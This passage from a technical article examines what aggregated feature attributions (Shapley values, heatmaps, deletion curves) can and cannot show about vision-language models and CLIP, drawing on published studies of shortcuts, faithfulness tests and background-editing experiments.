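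Suppose there are four regions, and the probability of "bus" is 0.3 with the first region and 0.9 after each of the other three. The score for "bus" is 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. A word like "of", with a probability of 0.95 throughout, scores 0. Chen and colleagues interpret a high score as reliance on the image and a low score as reliance on a language prior, which is what the model expects from the text alone.

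They do not only compare a word's probability with the full image and without it, because that probability may rise and then fall as more regions become visible. If "bus" had a probability of 0.4 without the image, 0.9 with only the bus visible and 0.4 with the whole street visible, this comparison would wrongly suggest that the image had no effect.

An analyst should check which version of the method produced these scores before averaging them. Unlike the formula, the pseudocode in the paper's supplement adds up how far each probability is below the highest one, which gives "bus" a score of 0.6 instead of the formula's 1.8. A word with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 would score 0.6 by the formula and 1.8 by the pseudocode, so the two versions rank these words in opposite orders. Both scores also grow with the number of regions, n, so the analyst should divide by n before combining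 images with different numbers of regions.

Earlier words in the answer make a word's score harder to interpret. If a model has already written "a man skiing down a hill covered in", the word "snow" is likely even if most of the image is hidden, so its score will be low. But the model may have written "skiing" because of the image. A caption that depends heavily on the image can therefore contain many words with low scores, and an average over all words would understate this dependence.

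Chen and colleagues also report dataset-wide figures that give a rough idea of how much the image matters. They measured the average probability of the generated words while adding the most important image regions first, and again while removing those regions first. For LLaVA-1.5's captions of COCO photographs, the average was 0.60 when adding regions and 0.46 when removing them. For its answers to visual questions from the MMVP benchmark, the averages were 0.80 and 0.75, so the order of adding or removing regions made less difference. Chen and colleagues attribute their method's smaller advantage over other methods on such questions to the model's reliance on reasoning and language priors. The comparison is not controlled, because the two datasets differ in both images and tasks.

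## What an aggregate attribution cannot establish

An image with a small share of the attribution can still change the output, as Qwen2.5-VL's rating of the word "nature" showed. Averaging over a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the share, but a small share still would not establish that the image has little effect. Even a feature that scores exactly zero on every input in a dataset can affect the output.

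### Low scores and unused features

People do treat low scores as proof that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, examine this step mathematically. They define the aggregate SHAP value of feature i as its mean absolute Shapley value over the data distribution μ:

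$$\overline{\phi_i} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\,|\phi_i(x)|$$

They hide features in the usual way for SHAP, with values from other inputs:

$$v_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\big[f(x_S, X_{S^c})\big]$$

Here x_S contains the visible features, and the rest come from a random input X. This combination may never occur in the data, but the model's output for it still counts toward the attribution.

In their main example, there are two features and all the data lie on a ring. The function clearly changes with feature 1 along the ring, but the Shapley value of feature 1 is zero at every point on it. A smaller version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the data contain only the four cells in bold, equally often, and the model gives these outputs:

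| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | −3 | **0** | 3 |
| Middle | **1** | 0 | **−1** |
| Bottom | −3 | **0** | 3 |

The model depends on the column, since moving from left to right in the middle row changes the output from 1 to −1. To find the column's Shapley value for the left-hand bold cell, consider both orders:

- If the column comes first, the row is still hidden. Half of the data are in the middle row, where the output is 1, and half are in the top or bottom row, where it is −3. The average is −1. The average with both features hidden is 0, so the column contributes −1.
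- If the column comes second, the row is already known to be the middle one. The output is 1, and the average with only the row known is 0, so the column contributes +1.

The two contributions average to zero, and the other three bold cells also give zero. The contributions cancel only because the corners, which never occur in the data, have values of −3 and 3.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that a Shapley value of zero for one input does not mean the feature is unused, and suggests checking whether the values vary across inputs. This check can identify a feature that has no effect on some inputs and a large effect on others. It would not help here because all four values are zero, so their variance is also zero.

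Such exact cancellation is unlikely to occur by accident in a trained model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a linear program to find their examples. But partial cancellation could still lower a score, and someone who wanted to hide a feature's influence could arrange full cancellation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that exploited the same weakness to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

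Their remedy is to include the unrealistic combinations in the average. They define the extended support as every combination of the values that the features take individually. They prove that a function does not depend on feature i anywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's Shapley value is zero at every point of it. In the grid, the column has a Shapley value of −2 or +2 in each corner. An analyst can apply the remedy by putting the inputs in a table with one column per feature, shuffling each column separately and computing the SHAP values on the shuffled table. For the grid, shuffling would put about a quarter of the inputs in the corners and raise the aggregate from 0 to about 0.5.

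A second theorem covers scores that are small but not zero. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, there are d features, and feature i's aggregate score on the extended distribution is at most ε. Then the mean squared difference between the model and some function that ignores feature i is less than d²ε. A similar bound, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP even if it estimates the true Shapley values poorly.

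These results concern tables of numbers, so applying them to a vision-language model requires some inference. If every image patch is a feature, shuffling produces images whose patches come from different photographs. The bound is also very weak with many features. With a total of 40 patches and words, d² is 1,600. Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00016.

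Treating the whole image as one feature and the whole question as another works better. Shuffling then pairs each photograph with a random question but leaves both intact. With d = 2 the bound is 4ε, so an aggregate of 0.01 for the image would mean that some function of the question alone differs from the model by a root-mean-square of less than 0.2. The bound does not apply to MM-SHAP's published values, because MM-SHAP does not draw its replacements from other inputs.

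Averaging attributions over randomly paired images and questions can make a high image score harder to interpret, although it makes a low score safer to interpret. For example, a model may use the image to answer that there is no zebra in a photograph of a kitchen, but the same model might answer questions about zebras that are in the photograph from the text alone. The image would then have a high score over the random pairs, even though the model rarely relies on it for the questions people actually ask.

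### High scores and redundant cues

Suppose a model outputs 1 for "tennis" if an image contains a racket or a court, and 0 otherwise. In a photograph with both, whichever cue is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each cue has a Shapley value of 0.5. If only the racket were hidden, the output would stay at 1 because the court would still be visible, so a cue's Shapley value can differ from the effect of hiding it.

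Two other models give the racket the same score:

| Model | Racket only | Court only | Both | Racket's Shapley value with both | Drop when the racket is hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either cue is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each cue adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Needs both cues | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If a thousand photographs all showed a racket and a court, every model would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of zero, but the analyst would know no more about the effect of hiding the racket than after the first photograph.

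As in the bus example, masking one part at a time would miss the evidence that the parts share. For the model that accepts either cue, the racket and the court would each score zero, although masking both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Objects often appear together like this in real photographs, including many of those behind the CLIP failures that Moeller and colleagues sorted.

Splitting the data can help if the cues sometimes appear separately. For example, if 900 photographs show both cues, 50 show only a racket and 50 show only a court, the racket's mean attribution over all 1,000 is 0.5 for the model that accepts either cue, 0.475 for the one that adds them and 0.45 for the one that needs both. These means are hard to tell apart, but in the 50 photographs with only a racket they are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the two cues always appear together, the analyst has to edit the images to separate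 them.

### Small changes to a feature

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that many attribution methods cannot reliably show what happens if a feature changes slightly instead of disappearing. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

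SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties (integrated gradients under mild conditions), while LIME does not. The theorem also requires that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes under study, and that the model class is rich enough. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second requirement because they can represent piecewise linear functions with many pieces.

Suppose the analyst sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the model reacts to small changes in a feature. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly recognising a model that does not react, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising one that does. Both refer to the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

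$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in this worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

The proof relies on the fact that a complete method compares the input with a distant baseline, so the model's behaviour in between can vary without affecting the score. Take one feature, the brightness of a patch, with black (0) as the baseline and a brightness of 0.6 in the photograph. In model A, the output rises from 0 to 0.8 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then stays at 0.8. In model B, the output stays at 0 up to a brightness of 0.5, then climbs steeply and reaches 0.8 at 0.6. The patch's attribution is 0.8 in both models. Yet if the brightness increases to 0.62, A's output does not change, while B's rises to 0.96. The proof generalises this by fixing any behaviour near the input and then changing the function elsewhere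 until the attribution takes any chosen value. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many.

The theorem concerns attributions at a single input, so more inputs might seem to solve the problem. Averaging does reduce noise, and it shows whether a score is typical. But the same construction should work for any finite sample if the changes under study are small enough. A flexible model can have the same output at each sampled brightness and at the baseline, whether it is flat or steep around each of those points. A thousand attributions would then be identical for both versions, and so would their average. (This extends the argument of Bilodeau and colleagues, who do not state it for averages.)

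Such a model would need a separate bend near every sampled value, which becomes less plausible as the sample grows. So if the analyst assumes that the output changes smoothly, the individual scores are informative. Models A and B have the same attribution at a brightness of 0.6, but at 0.4 the attribution is 0.8 for model A and 0 for model B. A plot of the scores against brightness would show where each model reacts. Averaging the scores into one number loses most of this information.

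Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions fail on ordinary trained networks, which a worst-case theorem does not show. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and checked whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. But the image features were single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own, so the scores of whole objects might predict more.

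They advise defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. In their example, ten pixels lie under a watermark, and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in those pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This method is slow, but it measures what the analyst wants to know. They also prove that the plain gradient is enough for very small changes.

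### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A model may have a shortcut even if a summary of its attributions shows none. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by building shortcuts into image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same cue to images the model had placed in other classes, and counted the model as flawed only if more than 85% of those images switched to the class trained with the cue. To count as clean, a model had to switch fewer than 10% of the images for every cue and class.

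They then compared heatmaps from flawed and clean models, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For integrated gradients and the hospital tag, the results were:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
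| Clean model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Flawed against clean model, both on images without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps often highlighted the tag when it was present. The second row shows that the clean models' heatmaps also highlighted it, especially for dogs, so a high average score for a tag is not enough to establish a shortcut. Comparing several networks on the same photographs, as Hinns and Martens did with watermarks, gives some protection against such false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. An average over named segments would have the same difficulty, because blur is a property of the background, not a named object.

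Adebayo and colleagues interpret the third row as a sign that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. But 0.35 is only weak similarity on their scale, so the flawed and clean models had rather different maps even without the tag. An auditor would find this difference hard to use, because there is usually no clean version of the model to compare with and a different map is not obviously suspicious.

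Their study of 200 people gives better support for the conclusion. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and a random half received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
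| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The only people who clearly rejected the model had both a warning and the TCAV scores. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but the tests confirmed that it misses cues left out of its concepts.

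In a direct reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that the explanations contain more information than people can see. The paper first shows that the similarity measure can be misleading. On images without the cue, the similarity between maps from flawed and clean models was 0.991 when the maps were ideal and 0.996 when they were pure noise. The researchers therefore replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each of three cues (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models on simple synthetic images. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested whether it could recognise the remaining 30 of each.

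Given a single integrated-gradients heatmap, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and 99% to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. People could see no obvious sign of a shortcut in those heatmaps.

This is encouraging for aggregation, since statistics can detect a faint but consistent difference that a human reader can miss. However, the classifier needed 140 models with known labels, half of which had the shortcut it was meant to detect. An auditor with one large vision-language model and no suspected shortcut has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues show that heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut, but an auditor would still need a way to extract it without knowing the cue.

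### Other populations

An aggregate describes the inputs in the sample, and the model may later receive different ones. The simplest change is a new mixture of the same kinds of input. Suppose the image share is 60% for colour questions and 30% for yes/no questions, and the sample has 1,350 of the first and 150 of the second. The average is 57%. If nine tenths of the users' questions are yes/no questions, the analyst can reweight the two groups:

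$$0.1 \times 60\% + 0.9 \times 30\% = 33\%$$

The new figure depends mostly on the 150 yes/no questions, so it is less precise. If the standard deviation within each group is 12 points and the inputs are independent, the standard error rises from 0.31 to 0.88 points. Reweighting also assumes that each group's average stays the same. The users' yes/no questions may be harder, or concern screenshots instead of photographs, and the difference would not show in the original sample.

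Reweighting is impossible if the sample contains no inputs of the new kind. Suppose the sample for the three tennis models contains only photographs with both cues. If users then upload pictures of rackets in a shop window, the first model outputs 1 for "tennis", the second 0.5 and the third 0. The original aggregates were correct for all three models, but no one could have predicted this difference from them.

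The flawed X-ray models of Adebayo and colleagues had learned to associate a tag with one class. If a hospital whose X-rays have no tags tested such a model on its own images, the tag could not appear in any table of average scores, however many images the hospital used. At a hospital that puts the tag on every X-ray, the model would probably assign most images to the associated class. To confirm a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on inputs that contain the cue, for the class it is linked to. An auditor's sample therefore has to include the cues that will be present when the model is used, even if they are missing from the data at hand.

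## Testing a general claim against the model

A claim based on many attributions can fail because the attributions do not reflect what the model used, or because the analyst drew a false conclusion from accurate ones. Faithfulness tests check the attributions, one output at a time. To test the claim itself, the analyst has to use it to predict what the model will do on new inputs.

A general claim about a model can be false even when the attributions behind it are accurate. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common assumption that a vision-language model is more reliable when its attention is concentrated on a small area. They used LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, so the attention maps had some connection with what the models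 used. But over 3,090 inputs, the correlation between concentrated attention and a correct answer was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036).

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports that a classifier given 11 features of the attention maps correctly predicted whether an answer was right only 52% to 55% of the time. A more complex classifier did better in a separate test, ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one with a probability of 0.725. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness that its sharpness does not capture. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attend to the right evidence in their deeper layers and still answer wrongly, which may partly explain the weak link between attention and correctness.

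### Deletion and insertion curves

A common faithfulness test removes the highest-scoring parts of an image and records how the output changes. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi apply it to heatmaps for CLIP, which they use to classify images by picking the best match among 1,000 class names. They replace the pixels with random noise from highest score to lowest, about 0.5% at each of 100 steps. The deletion curve plots accuracy against the share of pixels replaced. For the insertion curve, they start from a blank canvas and reveal the pixels in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion, so the area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

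Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI) groups patches that CLIP represents similarly, blocks the model's attention to one group at a time and measures how far the match score falls. In the paper that introduced it, CCI had a deletion area of 0.181 and an insertion area of 0.418 on ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.246 and 0.384 for the next best method, Grad-ECLIP.

These areas are hard to interpret because noisy images are unlike anything in the training data. Halfway along the deletion curve, noise covers a quarter of the image, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. If a method's highest scores are scattered over the whole image, deletion also spreads noise everywhere, which could damage recognition more than removing one compact object. The method would then get a good deletion score without having found the evidence the model uses.

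Hiding random regions as a control shows how much of the fall in accuracy comes from removing any part of the image. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), a model answered 83.8% of the questions in a visual benchmark correctly. Hiding the regions with the most attention reduced this to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions reduced it to 77.7%. About 41 points of the fall therefore came from hiding the high-attention regions in particular, and the other 6 would probably have occurred whichever regions were hidden. Even with a control, deletion can miss redundant evidence. For example, hiding the racket may not change the answer if the court is still visible.

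### Random weights and agreement between methods

Comparing a model with a randomly weighted copy, as suggested above for mean heatmaps, also tests single attributions. This test is called parameter randomisation, and an attribution method fails it if its heatmaps hardly change. Randomising one layer at a time, starting from the output, shows which layers a heatmap depends on.

This test can only rule methods out, because a method that produced a different pattern of noise for every set of weights would also pass it.

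Analysts also compare several attribution methods on the same inputs. Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since occlusion and Shapley values should give different scores to a redundant cue. Agreement is only weak evidence that the methods are right, because they can share a source of error. For example, integrated gradients and a masking method with the same black baseline could both give too low a score to a black bus. The six methods that Hinns and Martens compared also had a possible source of error in common, since they all used the same segmentation.

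### Random and systematic errors

Averaging removes an error only if the error varies in direction from one input to the next. If each heatmap misplaces some attribution at random, averaging 10,000 independent heatmaps reduces the typical error to a hundredth of its size, but an error that every heatmap shares remains in full. Three evaluations from 2026 found many such systematic errors.

*AnswerMap* (2026) introduces a masking method of the same name and compares it with others. The method divides an image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, and the model is prompted to say whether the object or text in question is in each strip, seeing one strip at a time. Each grid cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. This takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid.

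In one test, the model pointed at a described object, and the researchers checked whether each heatmap scored that point highly. They measured the probability that the heatmap ranked the cell containing the point above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. In the other test, they greyed out the 8 highest-scoring cells of 64 and counted how many correct answers changed. The results for the text generator Qwen3-VL-4B were:

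| Method | Ranking of the model's own point | Answers changed, text in images | Answers changed, objects and relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

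A score of 0.380 over 800 examples is too far below chance to come from random errors. The researchers attribute it to attention sinks, which receive most of the attention no matter where the object is. But attention does not always fail. The best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.634, and attention did well in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, so an analyst should test the method on the model under study.

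Blurring the cells instead of greying them out barely changed the deletion results (54.0% of answers changed, compared with 53.4%), so the grey patches do not explain those results. The researchers also computed AnswerMap on a different photograph while keeping the original point. The score fell to 0.475, so the method does not simply favour places where objects usually are.

AnswerMap's developers made the comparison, and AnswerMap beat occlusion in the deletion test by only 4.6 points for this model and by less than one point for each of three others. AnswerMap also makes a systematic error. If a photograph contains two buses in different rows and columns, it also gives high scores to the two empty cells where those rows and columns cross.

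Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, compared heatmaps with regions they had first shown to affect the answer. They took X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities and asked six text generators questions such as whether there was evidence of an enlarged heart. For each correct answer, an image-editing model removed the abnormality inside the box and separately edited everything outside it. The researchers kept a question only if the answer changed after the edit inside the box and stayed the same after the edits outside it. This left about 1.5% to 20% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset.

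They then tested 11 existing attribution methods and their own, MedFocus, which blacks out one named part of the body at a time and measures how much less probable the original output becomes. In the table below, precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the experts' box, recall is the share of the box that the highlighted area covers, and overlap is the area common to both divided by the area they cover together. These are the results for direct answers on one dataset, ImaGenome:

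| Method | Overlap | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Integrated gradients | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| Occlusion | 22% | 60% | 37% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 39% | 100% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 65% | 80% |

Gradient-weighted attention had the second-highest overlap, but its recall was almost 100% on all three datasets, so it probably highlighted nearly the whole image. If so, the boxes covered about 39% of the image on average, and a region placed at random would also have a precision of roughly 39%. Integrated gradients did only slightly better than random placement, and occlusion did clearly better. Attention rollout had a precision of 13%, so it tended to highlight areas outside the box. Overly broad maps and misplaced maps are both systematic errors, so a larger sample of X-rays would not correct them.

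Xiong and colleagues converted heatmaps to boxes by keeping only the highest tenth of the scores, which put some methods at a disadvantage. Tuning the threshold for each method and model raised the overlap over all three datasets from 13% to 26% for integrated gradients and from 20% to 26% for occlusion. The very broad maps of gradient-weighted attention also scored about 26%, so the tuned heatmaps were no better on this measure. MedFocus scored 38%, but it takes its body parts from ImaGenome, which may have raised its score. On the VinDR-CXR dataset, it led occlusion by only 15% to 14%.

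*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which two models give the same answers for different reasons. The images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many red circles are left of the blue pentagon?" In one model's training images, every red circle was left of the blue pentagon, so the model could count all the red circles and ignore their position. The other model's training images also had red circles elsewhere, so it had to learn the spatial relation. The shortcut model was always right on images like those it had trained on, but only 49% of the time on images with the additional circles.

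A useful attribution method should distinguish a model that uses a shortcut from one that uses the spatial relation. Belsare and colleagues measured how much of each model's attribution fell on the objects needed for the answer. MultiViz, which uses gradients, put about 44% there for both models. MultiSHAP, which computes Shapley values for pairs of words and image patches, put 69% there for the shortcut model and 62% for the other. DIME, an extension of LIME to several modalities, spread its scores so widely that some landed on the right objects by accident. Averaging MultiViz's scores over more questions would have made the 44% more precise without revealing that one model used a shortcut.

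Some of their other criticisms are less convincing. MultiSHAP also highlighted red circles on the wrong side of the pentagon, which they count as an error because removing these circles would not change the right answer. But moving one to the left of the pentagon would change it, so a model that counts correctly has to check where each red circle is. They also criticise EMAP for attributing about 60% of the shortcut model's predictions to interaction between text and image. But the shortcut does need both, because the question names the colour and shape to count and the image shows how many there are. EMAP measures this interaction, which does not require spatial reasoning.

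### From a summary to a prediction

Suppose the mean heatmap scores suggest that a model takes some of its answers to colour questions from the background instead of the named object. The analyst can test this as follows:

1. Write down a prediction, such as "replacing the background will change at least 5% more answers than a control edit will".
2. Use photographs and questions that played no part in computing the summary or choosing the claim.
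3. Replace the background with a different kind of scene, for example a street with a beach. Keep the object the same and check that the right answer has not changed.
4. Make a control edit with the same software over the same area that leaves the suspected cue in place, for example by replacing the street with another similar street.
5. Count how often the answer changes after each edit and compare the two rates.

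The control edit matters because every edit leaves traces, such as blurred edges or odd lighting, and these can also change the answer. If the model samples its answers at random, the analyst should turn off the sampling or measure how often the answer changes when the same image is run twice.

In an invented case with 1,000 images for each edit, 18% of answers change when the background is replaced and 6% change under the control edit. The difference is 12 points, and its 95% confidence interval extends this far to each side:

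$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{1000} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{1000}} \approx 0.028$$

The interval is therefore about 9.2 to 14.8 points, which supports the prediction of at least 5 points. This calculation assumes that the analyst used different images for each edit. The analyst could instead apply both edits to the same 1,000 images. If 5% of answers then change under both edits, 13% only with the new background and 1% only under the control, the difference is still 12 points, but the interval narrows to ±2.2 points.

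The result supports the claim that the background affects some answers, but not that the model usually relies on it, since 82% of answers stayed the same. An answer can stay the same while its probability falls, for example from 0.95 to 0.60, so the analyst should record the probability if it is available.

This comparison tests the claim but not the value of the attributions, because someone could have guessed that backgrounds matter without computing any. To test the attributions, the analyst can compute them for the held-out images before editing and split the images into two halves by the background's attribution score. If the difference between the edits is 20 points in the high-scoring half and 4 in the low-scoring half, the attributions predict which answers depend on the background. If the difference is 12 points in both halves, the attributions don't predict this, even though the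 general claim is true.

Each group of inputs needs its own control rate. In a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture, *AnswerMap* compares the model's correct "yes" answers with "yes" answers about objects that were not there:

| "Yes" answer | Changed after deleting the highest-scoring region | Changed after deleting a random region | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
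| Object present | 41.0% | 1.4% | 39.6 points |
| Object absent | 69.5% | 11.2% | 58.3 points |

The wrong answers changed more often than the correct ones no matter what was deleted, so a single control rate for both groups would exaggerate how much more the wrong answers depended on the highlighted region.

The filter that Xiong and colleagues used for their X-rays also tests the general claim that the models base their answers on the abnormality. On ImaGenome, MedGemma-4B, a medical model, answered 58% of the questions correctly, and about a third of these correct answers passed both the edit inside the box and the edits outside it. Gemma3-4B, a general model, answered 85% correctly, but fewer than 4% of these answers passed. The right answer to every question was "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have perfect accuracy without ever changing its answer.

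Mudrakarta and colleagues similarly tested a claim about question words by comparing phrases that contained high-scoring words with harmless phrases. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model on changed inputs, given their impossibility results for attributions.

### Changing backgrounds for eighteen versions of CLIP

Agarwal and colleagues tested, on a much larger scale, researchers' common claim that CLIP recognises objects partly from their usual surroundings. An earlier benchmark, CounterAnimals, tested this with two sets of animal photographs, one easy for CLIP and one hard. The hard set was intended to show unusual backgrounds. CLIP was wrong on 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the sets also differed in other ways, such as the animals' poses.

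The researchers therefore created COVAR, a set of images in which they control what changes. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in the same 20 settings, including a beach, a railway track and a living room, which gave 33,000 images. They made 11 more versions of each, with changes such as a smaller object, a new viewpoint or a flipped image, for a total of 396,000.

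Replacing the background reduced the accuracy of one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, by an average of 23.8 points, but the drop varied widely between classes. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, and by more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels (birds that live by streams). A claim that CLIP depends on backgrounds is therefore much too broad, even for this version.

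The 23.8-point difference is measured against the original photographs, without a control edit, so some of it may come from damage that the editing model did to the objects. Small or finely patterned animals may have suffered most. Replacing each background with another of the same kind would show how much of the difference this damage explains. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 33,000 images come from only 1,650 photographs.

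The researchers also used their attribution method, CCI, to explain the errors. They computed a heatmap for each wrong class that CLIP chose, and called the error background-driven if the heatmap overlapped more with the background than with the object. These are the results for five of the eighteen versions, where "B" and "H" indicate the size of the model and the number after them is the width of a patch in pixels:

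| Version (training data) | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven errors, new background | Background-driven errors, smaller object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B/32 (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| B/32 (DataComp) | 55.8% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| B/16 (DataComp) | 55.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% | 30.5% |
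| H/14 (DFN, high resolution) | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

The last two columns are shares of the errors, not of all images. The two DataComp versions had almost the same accuracy on new backgrounds but different shares of background-driven errors, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Every version received the same edited images, so damage from editing is less of a problem for these comparisons than for the 23.8-point fall.

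The labels depend on CCI's heatmaps being right, so they are not independent evidence for those heatmaps. The share of background-driven errors roughly doubled when the object became smaller, which the researchers interpret as the model relying more on the background. But the background also covers more of these images, so an evenly spread heatmap would overlap with it more.

The two measures also differ on how much the background matters. OpenAI's B/16 was wrong on 47.8% of the images with new backgrounds, and 15.6% of those errors were background-driven, or about 7.5% of all the images. Its accuracy, however, had fallen by 23.8 points. Damage from editing could explain the gap, but so could a familiar background helping CLIP even when an unfamiliar one does not mislead it. If CLIP needs a stream to recognise a water ouzel, it may mistake the bird on a beach for another species. The heatmap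 for the wrong species would lie on the bird, so the error would not count as background-driven.

Finally, the researchers listed the classes that CLIP predicted most often for each background. For railway tracks, these were locomotive, bullet train and freight car. Bullet trains and freight cars are not among the 33 classes, so those predictions must be errors, and the tracks are a plausible cause. For deserts, the top prediction was the Arabian camel. This is weaker evidence because the camel is one of the 33 classes, so many of those predictions may be correct.

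### What to report with an aggregate

A reader can judge an aggregate attribution only if its authors describe how they obtained it. The table lists what they should state, using the bus model as an example, and what a reader should look out for if an item is missing:

| Item | Example | Warning sign if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 1,500 colour questions about 500 street photographs, each counted once | The claim is about "the model", with no mention of which inputs |
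| Exclusions | 120 further questions left out because the segmentation model found no bus | The sample is smaller than the dataset, or its size changes between tables |
| Output explained | The logit of the model's answer | The model writes whole sentences, but there is only one heatmap per answer |
| Attribution method and baseline | Shapley values, with hidden regions painted grey | Objects of one colour, such as black or grey, have unusually low scores |
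| Statistic | Mean absolute score for each region | "Important" could mean strong, frequent or often ranked first |
| Spread | Standard deviation between photographs, and an interval that allows for repeated photographs | There is one number, or an interval that looks very narrow for the number of photographs |
| Subgroups | Results by question type, and for right and wrong answers | The overall figure is close to 50%, which could be a mixture of high and low values |
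| Intervention | 18% of answers changed with a new background and 6% under the control edit | The authors write "relies on" or "because of" but never changed an input |

Exclusions deserve particular attention because they can leave a result that describes only a small minority of inputs. In the X-ray study, more than half of the direct-answer questions that remained after exclusions came from the two medical models, so the overall averages mostly describe those two. Xiong and colleagues report the number of questions for each model, so readers can check this.

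Readers can sometimes work out a missing detail from the numbers. If a heatmap's recall is near 100% but its precision is low, the highlighted area must be much larger than the experts' box. In COVAR, one version of CLIP is wrong on 38% of images and the causes of its errors add up to 67%, so the percentages for the causes must be shares of the errors, not of all images.

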